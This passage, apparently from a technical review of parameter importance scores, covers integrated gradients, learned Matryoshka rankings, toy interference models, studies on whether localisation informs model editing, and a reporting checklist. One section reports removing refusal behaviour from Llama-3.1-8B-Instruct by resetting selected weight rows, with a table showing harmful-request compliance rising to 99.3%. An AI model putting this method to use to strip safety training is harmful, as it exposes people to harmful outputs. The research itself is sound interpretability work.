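| w_1/2 + w_2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
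| min(2, w_1 + 2w_2) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Integrated gradients are identical in all three cases, so you can't tell from them whether deleting one parameter removes the whole output, half of it or none. They do add up to the correct effect of deleting both. Gradient times weight happens to give the exact effect of deleting either parameter alone in these cases, although it failed on the capped sum in the previous section.

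The theorem does not automatically apply to parameters. For a logit of a bias-free ReLU network, the integrated-gradients score with a zero baseline is w_i g_i / L, where L is the number of layers. Given the score, the weight w_i and L, one can calculate the slope g_i, and therefore how the logit responds to a small change in the weight. The theorem's conclusion is false for this family of functions because the architecture restricts how the output can depend on the parameters. The theorem also does not cover deleting a parameter, because deletion moves it all the way to a zero baseline, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

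Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. Measuring one deletion takes only one extra forward pass per input.

### Training a score for its task

Another response is to train the score on the task it will be used for. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution, which learns its ranking by gradient descent. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores do not have to add up to any particular total. More importantly, the user chooses the loss that the ranking is trained to minimise, and Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods of this kind.

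This is a good reply to the theorem, but it does not show that a learned ranking is right for any other task. Arora and colleagues usually replace the low-ranked parts during training, but they also tried replacing the high-ranked parts and training for the opposite answer. Each version did better on the test that matched its training. A learned ranking therefore needs to be tested on a task that was not used to train it.

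### Interference weights and known answers

Toy models make such a test possible because researchers can decide in advance which connections matter. Arora and colleagues rebuilt one that Olah and colleagues described in 2025. A fixed rule turns 128 input features into 128 outputs through a grid of connections, most of which are zero. A small network then learns to imitate the rule, but it must pass all the inputs through only 16 numbers, which mixes the features together. Multiplying the network's two weight matrices gives a 128 × 128 grid with some useful connections and many unwanted ones, called interference weights.

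A good score should rank the useful connections above the interference. Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka attribution with expected gradients and several simpler scores based on connection size and how often features are active.

| Standard | Best result |
|---|---|
| Finding the connections in the original rule | Expected gradients |
| Finding the connections with large single-deletion effects | Expected gradients and both versions of Matryoshka attribution, all nearly perfect |
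| Lowest loss when the network keeps only the top-ranked connections | Matryoshka attribution trained with Adam |

Which method is best depends on the standard used to judge it, even in a network this small. Keeping only the connections that Matryoshka attribution ranked highest gave a lower loss than the complete network, because the ranking put the connections that cause harmful interference last. An engineer would want that result, but the trained network does use those connections, so a researcher explaining its output should not treat them as unimportant.

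The original rule is also an imperfect standard for judging a score, because sixteen numbers may be too few to represent every connection in the rule. A score should not be rated higher for finding a connection that the network never learned.

The test also does not score single parameters. Each of the 16,384 connections is a sum involving 16 learned weights, and each learned weight affects 128 connections. Changing one parameter therefore cannot delete one connection. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their parameter decomposition on small networks with known mechanisms, but their method looked for directions in parameter space. A more direct test would set a network's weights by hand, so that every weight's role is known, and then add redundant and irrelevant weights.

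For large models, researchers sometimes check scores against earlier analyses. Arora and colleagues tested whether their scores identified neurons that previous work had linked to arithmetic and similar tasks in a Llama model. The method ranked these neurons very highly with one value of an Adam optimiser setting, but did no better than chance with a much smaller value. Earlier analyses can also be wrong or incomplete, so a mismatch does not prove that the new score is wrong.

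### Importance and the best place to edit

Many researchers have tested a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and checking whether the behaviour changes. The spam neuron shows why this is weak evidence. Its logit is w_1 + 2w_2, which equals 1 when w_1 = 3 and w_2 = −1. Reducing w_1 by 1 or w_2 by 0.5 lowers the logit to 0, so a successful edit doesn't show which weight matters more. Deleting w_1 has a larger effect than deleting w_2, but w_2 needs the smaller edit.

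In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. It then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights of one feedforward layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer.

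The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded almost completely in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. Their results concern whole layers and short factual sentences, so they do not directly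 test scores for single weights.

A later experiment gives a stronger reason not to use edits as evidence. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Editing these heads with a standard method improved the model's answers more than editing 16 random heads did, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

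Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked equally well. So an effective edit shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that location to produce it.

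A score can still help us choose an edit if it measures the effect of that edit. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has learned to refuse harmful requests, with the base model it came from. They trained scores for rows of the weight matrices to find which rows would remove the refusals if reset to their base values. They then reset the top 1%. The table gives percentages, and a higher figure in the first column means the model complied with more harmful requests on a test they had not used for training.

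| Version | Harmful requests | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Reset rows chosen by expected gradients | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Reset rows chosen by learned scores | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 |

Editing the rows chosen by either ranking removes refusals, but using the learned scores preserves other abilities much better. This supports using the learned scores to choose rows for this edit. It does not show that refusal is located only in those rows, since a different 1% of rows might work just as well, and the main comparison does not include a random choice of rows.

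### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes an importance score should give enough detail for readers to work out which question it addresses and to repeat the test.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact logit, probability or loss | An estimate can be accurate for a logit and badly wrong for a probability |
| Data | Which examples, how many, and how the scores combine them | Rankings can change from one small sample to another |
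| Unit | Single weight, row, filter or layer, and how the weights' scores combine | Good results for filters are weak evidence about single weights |
| Baseline | Zero, initial value, earlier checkpoint or another replacement | A weight unchanged since the baseline scores zero |
| Sign | Signed, absolute or squared, and whether this step comes before averaging | Positive and negative effects can cancel |
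| Joint-deletion check | The measured effect of deleting the selected group, next to the sum of its scores | Backups and interactions can make the sum badly wrong |
| Random control | The effect of deleting equally many random parameters from the same layers, over several draws | The number of deletions in each layer may explain the result without any help from the ranking |
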